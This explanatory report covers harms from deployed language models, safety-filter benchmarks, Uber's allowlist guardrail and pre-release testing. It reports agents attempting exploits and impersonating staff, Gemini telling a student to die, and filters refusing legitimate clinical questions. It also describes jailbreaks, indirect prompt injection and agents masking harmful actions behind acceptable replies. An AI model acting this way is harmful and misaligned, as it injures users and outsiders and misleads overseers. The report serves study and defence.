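# Industry responses to harms from deployed large language models: safety tools, review practices, standards and liability

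## What harm have deployed language models done?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, code or instructions to other software. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on LLMs, as do many search engines, customer-service desks, coding tools and companion apps. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) puts its weekly users at 100 million in late 2023 and 700 million by August 2025. With 700 million weekly users, a fault that appears once in a million conversations would occur 700 times a week if each user had one conversation.

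People have blamed LLM products for suicides, invented court citations, fake sexual images, fraud and computer break-ins. In response, companies have added filters and tests, standards bodies have issued guidelines, legislatures have imposed new duties, and injured people have sued. How well each response fits a harm depends on what went wrong and who could have stopped it.

### From developer to outsider

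Suppose a father asks the chat assistant on a pharmacy chain's website about his daughter's medicine, and it replies with a dose ten times too high. The company that trained the underlying model is the developer. The pharmacy chain, which built the model into a service for the public, is the deployer. The father is the user, and the daughter, who did not use the assistant herself, is an affected outsider.

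The developer had the earliest chance to prevent this harm, and could have prevented it for every pharmacy at once. It chose the training data, trained the model to hedge or refuse on risky questions, tested it and decided to release it. The pharmacy wrote the model's standing instructions. It could also have connected the assistant to a dosing table, filtered out impossible numbers, or had a pharmacist read each answer before it was sent. The father could have checked the leaflet, but the daughter had no way to prevent the harm.

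An LLM application often involves several parties besides the model's developer. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for LLM applications, distinguishes the firm that adapts a model to a specialist field, the software company that builds the prompts and tools around it, and the professional who reads and approves the output. Each leaves different records, such as evaluation reports, application logs or review records, and none of them sees the whole system. Developers also update models after release and deployers rewrite prompts, so a regulator may inspect one version and the public may use another a week later.

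One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, usually calls the developer a "provider". It does not count a person who uses a chatbot privately as a deployer, as *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper opens with two incidents from November 2024: Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. Together they show that harm can reach beyond a product's users, since the student was a user who could close the chat, while the outlets had no such option.

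Sometimes nobody can trace a harm back to the developer of the AI system involved. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the developer is unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023 in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of media reports. When a scam using a fake video runs on Facebook, reporters name Facebook's owner, Meta, but seldom the tool that made the video.

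### Seven kinds of harm

The harms that people attribute to deployed models fall into seven kinds. Several of the examples rest on allegations.

- Harm to users in crisis and to children. The parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking before his death, in a case dated 22 April 2026 on the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page.
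- False statements and bad advice. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated legal errors, as Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, recorded.
- Sexual or defamatory content about real people. From late December 2025 users had Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, sexualise pictures of real women and minors, at a rate that one estimate quoted by Booth put at 6,700 images an hour.
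- Bias and stereotyping. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic language and praise for Hitler shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters, an episode described in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University.
- Privacy and copyright. In September 2026 the New York medical school Weill Cornell Medicine learned that a radiology study had used patients' information without authorization, reportedly by putting it into AI tools, according to the AI Incident Database.
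- Misuse by criminals. Google alleged, in a case that Atherton dates to May 2026, that a group called Outsider Enterprise had used Gemini to build phishing sites for text-message scams.
- Actions by agents, meaning models that act through software tools such as browsers. In late October 2026 agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff, as the AI Incident Database records; three months earlier OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

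Some harms fall on the person using the model, such as a user in crisis or a lawyer who trusts an invented citation. Sexual images, scams and computer break-ins mostly hurt people who never used the product, and warnings in the chat window and terms of service do not protect them.

Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a formal result that sets a minimum rate for hallucinations, which are fluent statements without support in fact. For models whose stated probabilities match the frequencies in their training text, the rate can be no lower than the share of facts that appeared only once in that text. If a fifth of the facts of some kind appeared once, such a model will get at least about a fifth of them wrong when it generates them. Developers can still reduce hallucinations a great deal, chiefly by training models to decline to answer when they lack the information. Stanford HAI reports hallucination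 rates from 22% to 94% across 26 models in a test that penalised wrong answers but not refusals.

### What researchers count as a harm

Two recent reviews define harm much more broadly. Chen and colleagues selected 200 studies from 1,986 records and interviewed ten experts. They arranged harms along a development timeline. Chaturvedi and colleagues later grouped harms by the stage at which they begin, to determine who is accountable for a failure. Their classes are nearly the same as Chen's, although they present their approach as a departure from earlier taxonomies, which sort harms by type.

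| Where the harm arises | Chen and colleagues | Chaturvedi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Private, unconsented or biased training data; carbon, energy and hardware; badly paid data labelling; concentration of research resources | Leakage and memorisation of training data; environmental cost; exploitative labelling work |
| In the output | Stereotyping; toxic, false or privacy-violating content; factual errors, inconsistency and overconfidence | Bias, toxicity, misleading content and hallucination |
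| Through misuse | Hate speech and harassment; fraud and academic cheating; attacks on models and their data | Extremist propaganda, fraud, attacks on models and their data |
| Across society | Lost jobs and market concentration; manipulated public debate; unequal access to the technology | Changes to labour markets and democratic debate |
| In professional use | Errors in medicine, finance and justice; damage to education; intellectual property violations and devalued creative work | Clinical errors, biased decisions and damage to institutions |

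The main difference is that Chen's team cover a wider range of harms, including copyright, schooling and unequal access to computing power, which Chaturvedi's team do not list. But Chen's team consider only text models with at least seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they exclude Grok's sexualised pictures.

Both teams include carbon emissions and the wages of data labellers, which the seven kinds of harm above leave out. These harms may be as large as any of the others, but a safety filter cannot reduce them, and nobody can recover for them by suing over a particular answer.

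Neither Chen's taxonomy nor Chaturvedi's has a category for cases where a user is in crisis or an agent does damage without an attacker's involvement. Both teams treat agents mainly as something for attackers to hijack. The timing of their literature searches explains part of this, since Chen's ended in June 2025 and Chaturvedi's in March 2026. Habit may explain more, because the designers of most safety frameworks had false facts and toxic sentences in mind, and their frameworks miss harms that develop over a long relationship with a chatbot. According to Stanford HAI, Zhang and colleagues studied over 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of Replika, a companion app. They found six categories of harm, including self-inflicted harm and "relational transgression", and four roles for the chatbot, from perpetrator to enabler.

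### How many incidents?

Mandatory reporting of AI incidents is narrow and mostly confidential, so researchers count incidents reported in the news. Editors of the AI Incident Database logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022, according to Stanford HAI. The other main source, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026. Its six-month average was 326 a month, equivalent to about 3,900 a year. Both sources also cover AI systems other than language models, such as robotaxis and facial recognition.

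The tenfold gap arises because people check each entry in the AI Incident Database, while the OECD uses language models to sort about 1,000 news events a day, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD defines an "incident" as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The hazard label is broad enough that in October 2026 the monitor's entries included a speech in which SoftBank's chief executive warned about superintelligence. The monitor then held about 18,100 incidents and hazards. Allmendinger and colleagues screened its reports for actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, excluding those already in two other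 databases.

Figures for 2026 need even more care, because many of the records added that year describe older events. The newest record in the AI Incident Database was number 1361 when Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of February 2026 appeared, and number 1828 by mid-November, an increase of 467. Atherton, who edits the database, warns against treating clusters of records as evidence of how often incidents occur. After seeing reports of fake election videos in Kosovo, Atherton went back through the local press. As a result, about 15 of the 148 records added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a proportion that reflects this search rather than the country's share of the world's AI harm.

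Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, break a raw count into three factors. Put as a product:

reported incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that get reported

The database's count can rise because people use language models more, because harm per use rises, or because journalists catch a larger share of cases. The count rose about 55% from 2024 to 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew sevenfold between late 2023 and August 2025. Harm per use could have fallen during the rise in the count, or it could have risen if journalists caught a smaller share of cases. The count alone is not enough to determine which happened.

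Their test case shows that the measured increase in harm depends on what is counted. They searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. Two records matched in 2024 and twelve in 2025. Six of the twelve concerned individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Together, the 2025 records represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. The increase in the database from 2024 to 2025 was therefore threefold when counted by individual cases, sixfold by records, and several thousandfold by conversations.

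Press attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a bias in both directions, with public interest in AI bringing in more reports at first and editors later dropping them once failures look routine. The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which may mean only that other AI news has grown faster. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks 14 themes by their share of coverage, so privacy can appear to decline because deepfakes drew more headlines. Booth notes that reports of discrimination fell in 2025, but discrimination itself may not have fallen.

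Press archives are most likely to miss slow and private harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents, acknowledges that it over-represents acute, legally visible and alarming events, and it includes no accounts from children themselves. Companies fill little of the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues estimate that they report fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. Press archives are therefore good evidence that a kind of harm occurs, and of its minimum frequency, but poor evidence of whether models are becoming more or less dangerous.

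### Negligence, strict liability and penalties

The daughter discussed earlier is now in hospital with an overdose. The law offers three main ways to hold a company to account, and each depends on the answer to a different question.

To prove negligence, her family must show that the company owed her reasonable care, failed to provide it, and thereby caused the injury. They might prove that the pharmacy's staff ignored earlier complaints about wrong doses, or that the developer's managers released the model even though testers had seen it confuse milligrams with millilitres. A company that tested thoroughly and followed good industry practice has a defence, which is one reason voluntary standards can matter in court.

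Under strict product liability, the family must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. They don't have to show that the company was careless, so even a careful company can lose. They could allege a design defect, because the assistant lacked a simple check for impossible doses, or a failure to warn, because nothing told the father that the assistant could get doses wrong. This works only if the court accepts that a chatbot is a product. Many US courts also judge a design by asking whether a safer one was feasible, which brings back much of the argument about whether the company acted reasonably.

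A regulatory penalty is a fine or order that a public authority imposes for breaking a rule. If the law required a safety test for medical chatbots and a pharmacy skipped it, the regulator could act before anyone took a wrong dose. The fine normally goes to the state, so a patient's family would still need their own claim to recover a hospital bill, although the regulator's findings might help them prove it.

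In court, the family also needs evidence of what the assistant wrote and why. By the time a lawyer asks for it, the developer may have updated the model and the pharmacy may have rewritten its instructions, so the assistant may now answer the father's question with the correct dose.

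## How well do safety filters work?

The pharmacy chain in the earlier example cannot retrain the model behind its assistant, but it can use a safety filter, which is software that checks each question before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the customer. Many filters rely on a guard model, a separate model that labels a prompt or response as allowed or not allowed. How much harm a guard model catches and how many harmless messages it blocks depend heavily on whose definition of harm is used and how rare harmful messages are.

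### One message through the system

Suppose the father types his daughter's weight, asks how much of her medicine to give, and adds his phone number. An input filter first checks the message for abuse, requests for dangerous material and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules.

*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built at IBM that runs several small detectors at the same time, so the check takes no longer than the slowest detector. One kind of detector classifies the whole text, for example as health advice or self-harm. Another extracts details such as phone numbers. A third compares the text with stored documents to find copied material or to check facts against a trusted source. A "policy manager" then collects the findings and applies the customer's rules, for example by masking a phone number and passing on the rest of the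 message.

After the model writes its answer, an output filter checks that too. An innocent question can produce a harmful answer, so some harm appears only at this point. The system then sends the answer, rewrites part of it, or blocks it and shows a refusal instead. The output check can cause a noticeable delay, since the system may have to hold back text until the filter has read it, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA.

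Both filters would probably let the father's exchange through. His question is harmless, and an answer with ten times the right dose looks much like a correct one. Neither contains the violence, hate or self-harm that a guard model is typically trained to recognise. Some guard models also list unauthorized advice as a harm, but one that applied this label strictly would block the correct dose too. Catching the wrong dose would require the dosing table mentioned earlier.

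### Fixed lists and written policies

Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard each work from a fixed list of harms. Llama Guard 4's list has 14 categories. The companies labelled many examples according to their lists and trained the guards on them, so the guards learned the definitions from those examples. Google's ShieldGemma is a partial exception. Google trained it on four categories, but it also reads a short guideline sent with each request.

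Guards of this kind can be fast and cheap to run, but a deployer with different rules has to retrain them. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a mismatch reduces accuracy. The researchers took 32,460 conversations from nine existing collections and relabelled them under 15 kinds of harm. Three language models voted on each label, and people settled the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed. Before retraining, various sizes of Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma correctly classified 45 to 77% of conversations as safe or unsafe. After training on the new labels, nearly all of them reached 87 to 89%. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from differing definitions and unfamiliar material, which a deployer with enough labelled examples can fix. The gain was smaller on two collections that the researchers had kept out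 of the training data, where the retrained guards they tested scored 81 to 85%.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, checks each message against a policy that the deployer writes in ordinary language and sends with the message. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating, a category that no general list of harms would include. The forum can change its rules by editing the policy. Other developers have followed, and *Iris Content Guard* (2026) lists Mistral's Shieldstral as another guard that applies a policy supplied in the prompt.

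OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks, and that the model can be too slow and costly to run on everything. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out messages about subjects such as biology or self-harm, and sends only those to Safety Reasoner, its internal version of the model. Even so, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing in some launches.

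Safety filters also have difficulty with long policies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models received several policies at once and had to judge each item correctly under every one. The larger model did so for 46.3% of the items and the smaller for 43.6%.

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) set a harder version of this task. They paired 1,000 conversations with policies of about 16 rules each and asked models to identify the exact set of rules each conversation broke. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 38.6% of the sets right. The researchers then added rules that made exceptions to other rules or applied only under certain conditions, which brought the average policy to 29 rules, and the model's score fell to 2.0%. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 35.3% on the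 same policies. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and set out the relevant context, gpt-oss-safeguard's score rose to 42.3%, so it seems to apply single rules reasonably well but make more mistakes when it must combine them.

Most filters don't need an exact match, because one correctly identified violation is enough to block a message. But real policies often include exceptions, and the model did badly on rules of that kind. For example, a pharmacy might want to refuse questions about lethal doses except from its own pharmacists.

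A guard can also fail to apply the policy it receives. *LPG* (2026) tested this with messages that broke a policy, removing only the broken rules from the policy so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to read policies, changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. In the remaining cases, the models may have been relying on ideas of harm learned in training.

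### Fourteen guard models on one test

Three measures describe a filter's errors. Recall is the share of harmful items it catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guard models on 79,331 English texts, 43,393 of which they counted as harmful. They ranked the guards by recall because they considered missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content. The results below cover seven of the guards and include recall on three of the eight kinds of harm.

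| Guard model | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Recall: suicide and self-harm | Recall: threats | Recall: profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard (Alibaba) | 84% | 69% | 46% | 98% | 73% | 76% |
| Nemotron Safety (NVIDIA) | 77% | 75% | 31% | 93% | 61% | 85% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 74% | 73% | 33% | 96% | 58% | 56% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 45% | 82% | 12% | 96% | 34% | 14% |
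| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 33% | 79% | 11% | 82% | 21% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version (OpenAI) | 25% | 81% | 7% | 61% | 11% | 9% |
| MetaHateBERT (a hate-speech classifier) | 16% | 65% | 10% | 5% | 9% | 21% |

The paper does not give false positive rates, but they can be calculated from the precision and recall in its results table and its counts of safe and harmful texts. Its confusion matrices, which are charts of right and wrong verdicts, imply different rates for most of the guards. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the matrix implies a rate of about 21%, compared with 7% from the table. The table is more reliable because its accuracy figures are consistent with its precision and recall.

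Average recall across the 14 guards ranged from 78% for suicide and self-harm to 43% for threats. The 78% figure is based on only 173 texts, compared with 17,187 for threats. It is also weak evidence of how well guards detect harm that builds up over a long relationship with a chatbot, because they judged isolated texts. The correlation between a guard's size and its recall was weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

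The design of the benchmark explains a good part of the spread. All the safe texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text snippets with automatic toxicity scores between 0 and 1. Harsh and colleagues counted a snippet as harmful if its highest score was above 0.5 and as safe otherwise. About 79% of the "safe" snippets scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so the false positive rates mostly show how guards treat borderline text. Qwen Guard's false positive rate is 46% on all the safe snippets, but about 25% on those that scored 0.3 or lower.

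The same scores supply 73% of the harmful labels, so a guard does well if it agrees with an automatic toxicity scorer, whether or not a person would want the text blocked. Harsh and colleagues checked other cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7, and Qwen Guard had the highest recall at each one. This supports Qwen Guard's top ranking but does not show whether the labels match human judgment, since every cut-off uses the same scorer.

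The guards also covered different categories of content. NVIDIA trained Nemotron Safety on 23 categories, including profanity, and it caught 85% of the profanity. Llama Guard, which has no profanity category, caught 12%. That low rate is a failure only if the deployer wants to block swearing, and many would not.

Qwen Guard's lead depends on how its "controversial" label is counted. The model can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the model's recall would have been 47%, tenth among the 14, and its false positive rate about 7%. A deployer can therefore make the same model a much stricter or more lenient filter by changing how the system treats that label.

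The result for gpt-oss-safeguard needs the most caution because the model depends on the policy it receives, and Harsh and colleagues describe theirs only as a set of prompts specific to each category of harm. A policy's wording can matter a lot. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a model that screened 927 prompts to coding assistants was right 96.8% of the time with a full written policy and 64.6% of the time with a one-line instruction.

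The recall of gpt-oss-safeguard varies by test and is often well above 25%. OpenAI reports F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.9% for the smaller version on two public data sets. F1 combines precision and recall, so a guard with 25% recall could not score above 40% even if it never raised a false alarm. In *CourtGuard* (2026), the same model caught roughly 79 to 98% of the harmful prompts in several other collections. In the 14-guard benchmark, it caught 81% and 83% in two small sets of plainly dangerous requests, but only 20% of the toxic web snippets.

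However, gpt-oss-safeguard's poor result is not entirely an artefact. On the 11,553 texts that people had labelled, it caught 36% of the harmful ones, while Qwen Guard caught 95%. When "controversial" was counted as safe, Qwen Guard raised about as many false alarms as gpt-oss-safeguard but caught nearly twice as much. gpt-oss-safeguard was the weaker filter under the policy that Harsh and colleagues wrote, but their test does not show whether a better policy would close the gap.

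### Why most alarms can be false

More than half of the texts in that benchmark were harmful. In a real product this share, known as the base rate, is usually far lower, so a flagged text is more likely to be a false alarm than in the benchmark.

Take 10,000 messages of which 100 are harmful, and apply Qwen Guard's results from the benchmark. With 84% recall it catches 84 of the harmful messages and misses 16. With a 46% false positive rate it also flags 4,554 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Of the 4,638 messages that it flags, 1.8% are harmful, although its precision on the benchmark was 69%. In general:

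precision = (harmful share × recall) ÷ (harmful share × recall + harmless share × false positive rate)

When little of the content is harmful, the second term in the denominator dominates, and precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. At a base rate of 1% and a recall of 84%, the false positive rate must be no higher than about 0.85% for at least half the alarms to be correct. The base rate varies by product. ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts from a public chatbot demonstration, is about 7% toxic according to Artificial Analysis. The same filter would reach a precision of about 12% on those prompts.

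No company could run a chatbot that blocked 46% of harmless messages, but filters should raise far fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than they did in the benchmark. Most people ask about things like recipes, spreadsheets or train times, and nothing in their messages resembles an insult or a threat. Available measurements support this. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard wrongly rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%, compared with 11% in the 14-guard benchmark. More than half of the 1,805 prompts came from a collection designed to provoke wrong refusals, so the rate on everyday questions may be lower still. On harmless text queries from real traffic, the guards in *PGuard* (2026) blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% on average, except for two versions of Qwen3Guard, which blocked more.

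If recall stays at 84%, the 10,000 messages give these results at different false positive rates:

| False positive rate | Comparable measurement | False alarms | Flagged messages that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | Qwen Guard, all "safe" texts in the benchmark | 4,554 | 1.8% |
| 25% | Qwen Guard, only the least toxic of those texts | 2,475 | 3.3% |
| 5% | *PGuard*, upper end on real traffic | 495 | 14.5% |
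| 1% | A very accurate filter | 99 | 45.9% |

Even with a very accurate filter, about half of all alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a second check, but much less so if it closes somebody's account.

One way to reduce the problem is to run a fast classifier first and a slower model second, as OpenAI does. Suppose a second guard rereads the 4,638 flagged messages, keeps 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly keeps 5% of the harmless ones. The system would then catch 76 harmful messages and raise about 228 false alarms instead of 4,554. This calculation assumes that the two guards make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both will often misjudge the same borderline messages, so the gain would be smaller.

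Better training has not removed the trade-off between blocking harmless requests and missing harmful ones. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents a recent guard against jailbreaks and disguised requests, and reports a false positive rate of 26.8% and a miss rate of 15.6% across its tests. The guard's developers added training data in six rounds, but the guard repeatedly either caught more disguised harmful requests and blocked more disguised harmless ones, or caught fewer and blocked fewer.

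### Uber's production guardrail

General-purpose guards screen for content that is harmful in almost any setting. A company whose assistant has a narrow job can instead check whether a request belongs to that job. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this kind that the ride-hailing company Uber runs on its customer-facing agents.

Each agent has an allowlist and a blocklist, both written in plain language. The allowlist describes the requests the agent should handle and the replies it should give. The blocklist describes known attacks and, if the agent's owner wants, harmless off-topic requests. A language model drafts the allowlist by reading the agent's code, tools and instructions. At run time another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, compares each request and each final reply with the lists and returns "allow" or "block".

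Uber first runs a new filter in shadow mode, where it classifies live traffic without affecting customers. Staff review the results and add legitimate requests that the first draft of the allowlist missed. Uber tests later changes to the lists offline, has people review them, and runs them in shadow mode before applying them to a limited share of traffic. If the new version does worse, Uber returns to the old one.

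Pal and colleagues compared five versions on 2,000 test messages, about half of which the filter should have blocked.

| What the filter received | Accuracy | Wrongly approved | Wrongly blocked | Off-topic requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| An allowlist | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 83.3% |
| An allowlist revised after studying its errors | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 93.5% |
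| A blocklist only | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| The revised allowlist and a blocklist | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 96.8% |

The revised allowlist gave the highest accuracy. It cut wrongly approved messages from 249 to 47, while wrongly blocked ones went from 37 to 36. Adding a blocklist stopped another 27 bad messages but blocked 46 more good ones. The blocklist did badly by itself because it describes attacks, so it misses polite requests for things outside the agent's job.

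These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the allowlist works. The test messages are largely synthetic and concern four imaginary agents, for office work, Slack, banking and travel. Pal and colleagues based the correct answers on the same allowlists they gave the filter. They also used errors from the test set to revise the list, but overfitting does not explain the gain, because accuracy was 96.0% when they revised the list on one half of the data and tested it on the other.

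The paper reports that, in live use, the filter wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate requests and wrongly approves fewer than 2% of the requests it should block. To estimate such rates, a stronger model judges samples of traffic, and people review cases where it disagrees with the filter and some where the two agree. The paper does not give the number of cases behind the live figures.

Uber's choice of model shows that a business can find rejected legitimate requests harder to tolerate than missed attacks. In a preliminary comparison, the model Uber adopted approved 99 to 100% of legitimate requests but also 15% of a general set of attacks. Qwen3-8B approved only 7% of the attacks but rejected 7 to 15% of legitimate requests. A third model, Qwen3-VL-30B, also approved 7% of the attacks and still approved at least 96% of legitimate requests. Uber rejected it because it took 150 milliseconds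 to answer instead of 95, and the company wanted each check to take less than 100 milliseconds.

The evaluation does not cover attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, tampering with the agent's tools or memory, or indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent later reads. The filter reads only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, so an agent could carry out a harmful action and then report it in acceptable language. Preventing that requires limits on what the agent is permitted to do. Determined attackers still get past filters, including those that perform well on ordinary traffic.

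### When the filter blocks a better answer

Artificial Analysis advises developers of clinical tools and other high-stakes products to favour recall and accept more false positives. A study of medical questions shows that this approach can have drawbacks even when the filter correctly flags a dangerous question.

In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 harmful medical queries on subjects such as covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and suicide. Many use professional language, as a toxicologist might. The researchers placed filters in front of several models, so blocked queries received a standard refusal and never reached the model. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small version of Llama Guard, blocked 1,085 queries (98.6%). The paper reports a similar percentage for ShieldGemma, but its count of 1,044 blocked queries is 94.9% of the total. OpenAI's moderation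 service blocked 46%.

The study uses a metric called Safe Helpfulness to measure what users lose. A language model scores each response from 0 to 1. To get a full score, a response must leave out harmful detail and offer useful, clinically appropriate guidance, such as a general safety principle and advice to see a doctor. The study reports the average score over the harmful queries as a percentage.

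Without a filter, Meta's model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 96.2 on Safe Helpfulness, which means it nearly always withheld the dangerous details and said something useful. Adding Llama-Guard-3-1B as a filter in front of the model lowered the score to 1.3. A bare refusal scores 0 by definition, and only 1.4% of the queries got past the filter, so the average could hardly have been higher than 1.4. Li and colleagues compared the judge with human reviewers on whether responses were unsafe, but they report no comparison for Safe Helpfulness.

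Whether the filter is worth using depends on the model behind it. Without the filter, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of the queries, and the filter reduced this to 0.1%. It prevented about 17 unsafe answers but also caused more than a thousand refusals, most of which replaced a careful reply. The case for using the filter is much stronger with Mistral-7B-Instruct, where it reduced unsafe answers from 38.9% of the queries to 0.1%.

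Someone who asks about a fatal overdose because they are thinking of taking one may get more from a careful answer, or from a message that directs them to a crisis line, than from a standard refusal. Someone who asks in order to poison another person is not owed that consideration, but an input filter that returns the same sentence to both cannot distinguish between them. A deployer could partly address this by writing separate messages for different kinds of blocked query.

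The filters also stopped legitimate clinical questions. Llama-Guard-3-1B blocked either 64 or 74 of 1,000 harmless questions drawn from US medical licensing material (the paper gives both numbers). Examples of wrongly blocked queries include one about which drugs relieve breathing distress in dying patients, and another about the infusion rates at which two sedating drugs slow a patient's breathing and how clinicians can prevent it.

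## How are models tested and reviewed before release?

Before release, a developer has stronger options than safety filters, which act on a model people are already using. It can retrain the model, restrict who gets it, or hold it back. The leading developers now run a fairly standard sequence of tests before they decide, and they publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released on 22 September 2026.

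### From first tests to release

Companies do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the sister models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Testers use the helpful-only version to learn what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards, and the finished version to learn how it will behave with the public. Some tests use a single request and others a whole conversation, because a model that refuses at first may comply several messages later. Anthropic also runs an automated audit of the model's behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

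Testing also includes red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system behave badly, for example through jailbreaks or indirect prompt injection. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity in Opus 5.5. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. It also helped with legitimate security work most often, so training a model involves much the same trade-off as setting a filter.

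Outside evaluators get less time to test models. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI models can do, examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access for 10 business days and used five tasks, one of them a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it. METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic describes external testing as "consistent with" its own conclusion on AI research, which is weaker support than an audit would give.

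Anthropic compares the results with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules on which catastrophic risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The CB-1 threshold covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also concluded that AI had not lastingly doubled the pace of its development work.

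These comparisons require a lot of judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blogger's review of the system card for Anthropic's November models, calls them "a function of vibes". In one biology exercise, graders estimated that people without Claude Mythos 5.2 would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' submissions, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it.

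Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic got the answer on AI research wrong. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That range includes a doubling, but the central estimate falls just short of one, so the answer depends on how the company treats uncertainty.

The company then decides whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board.

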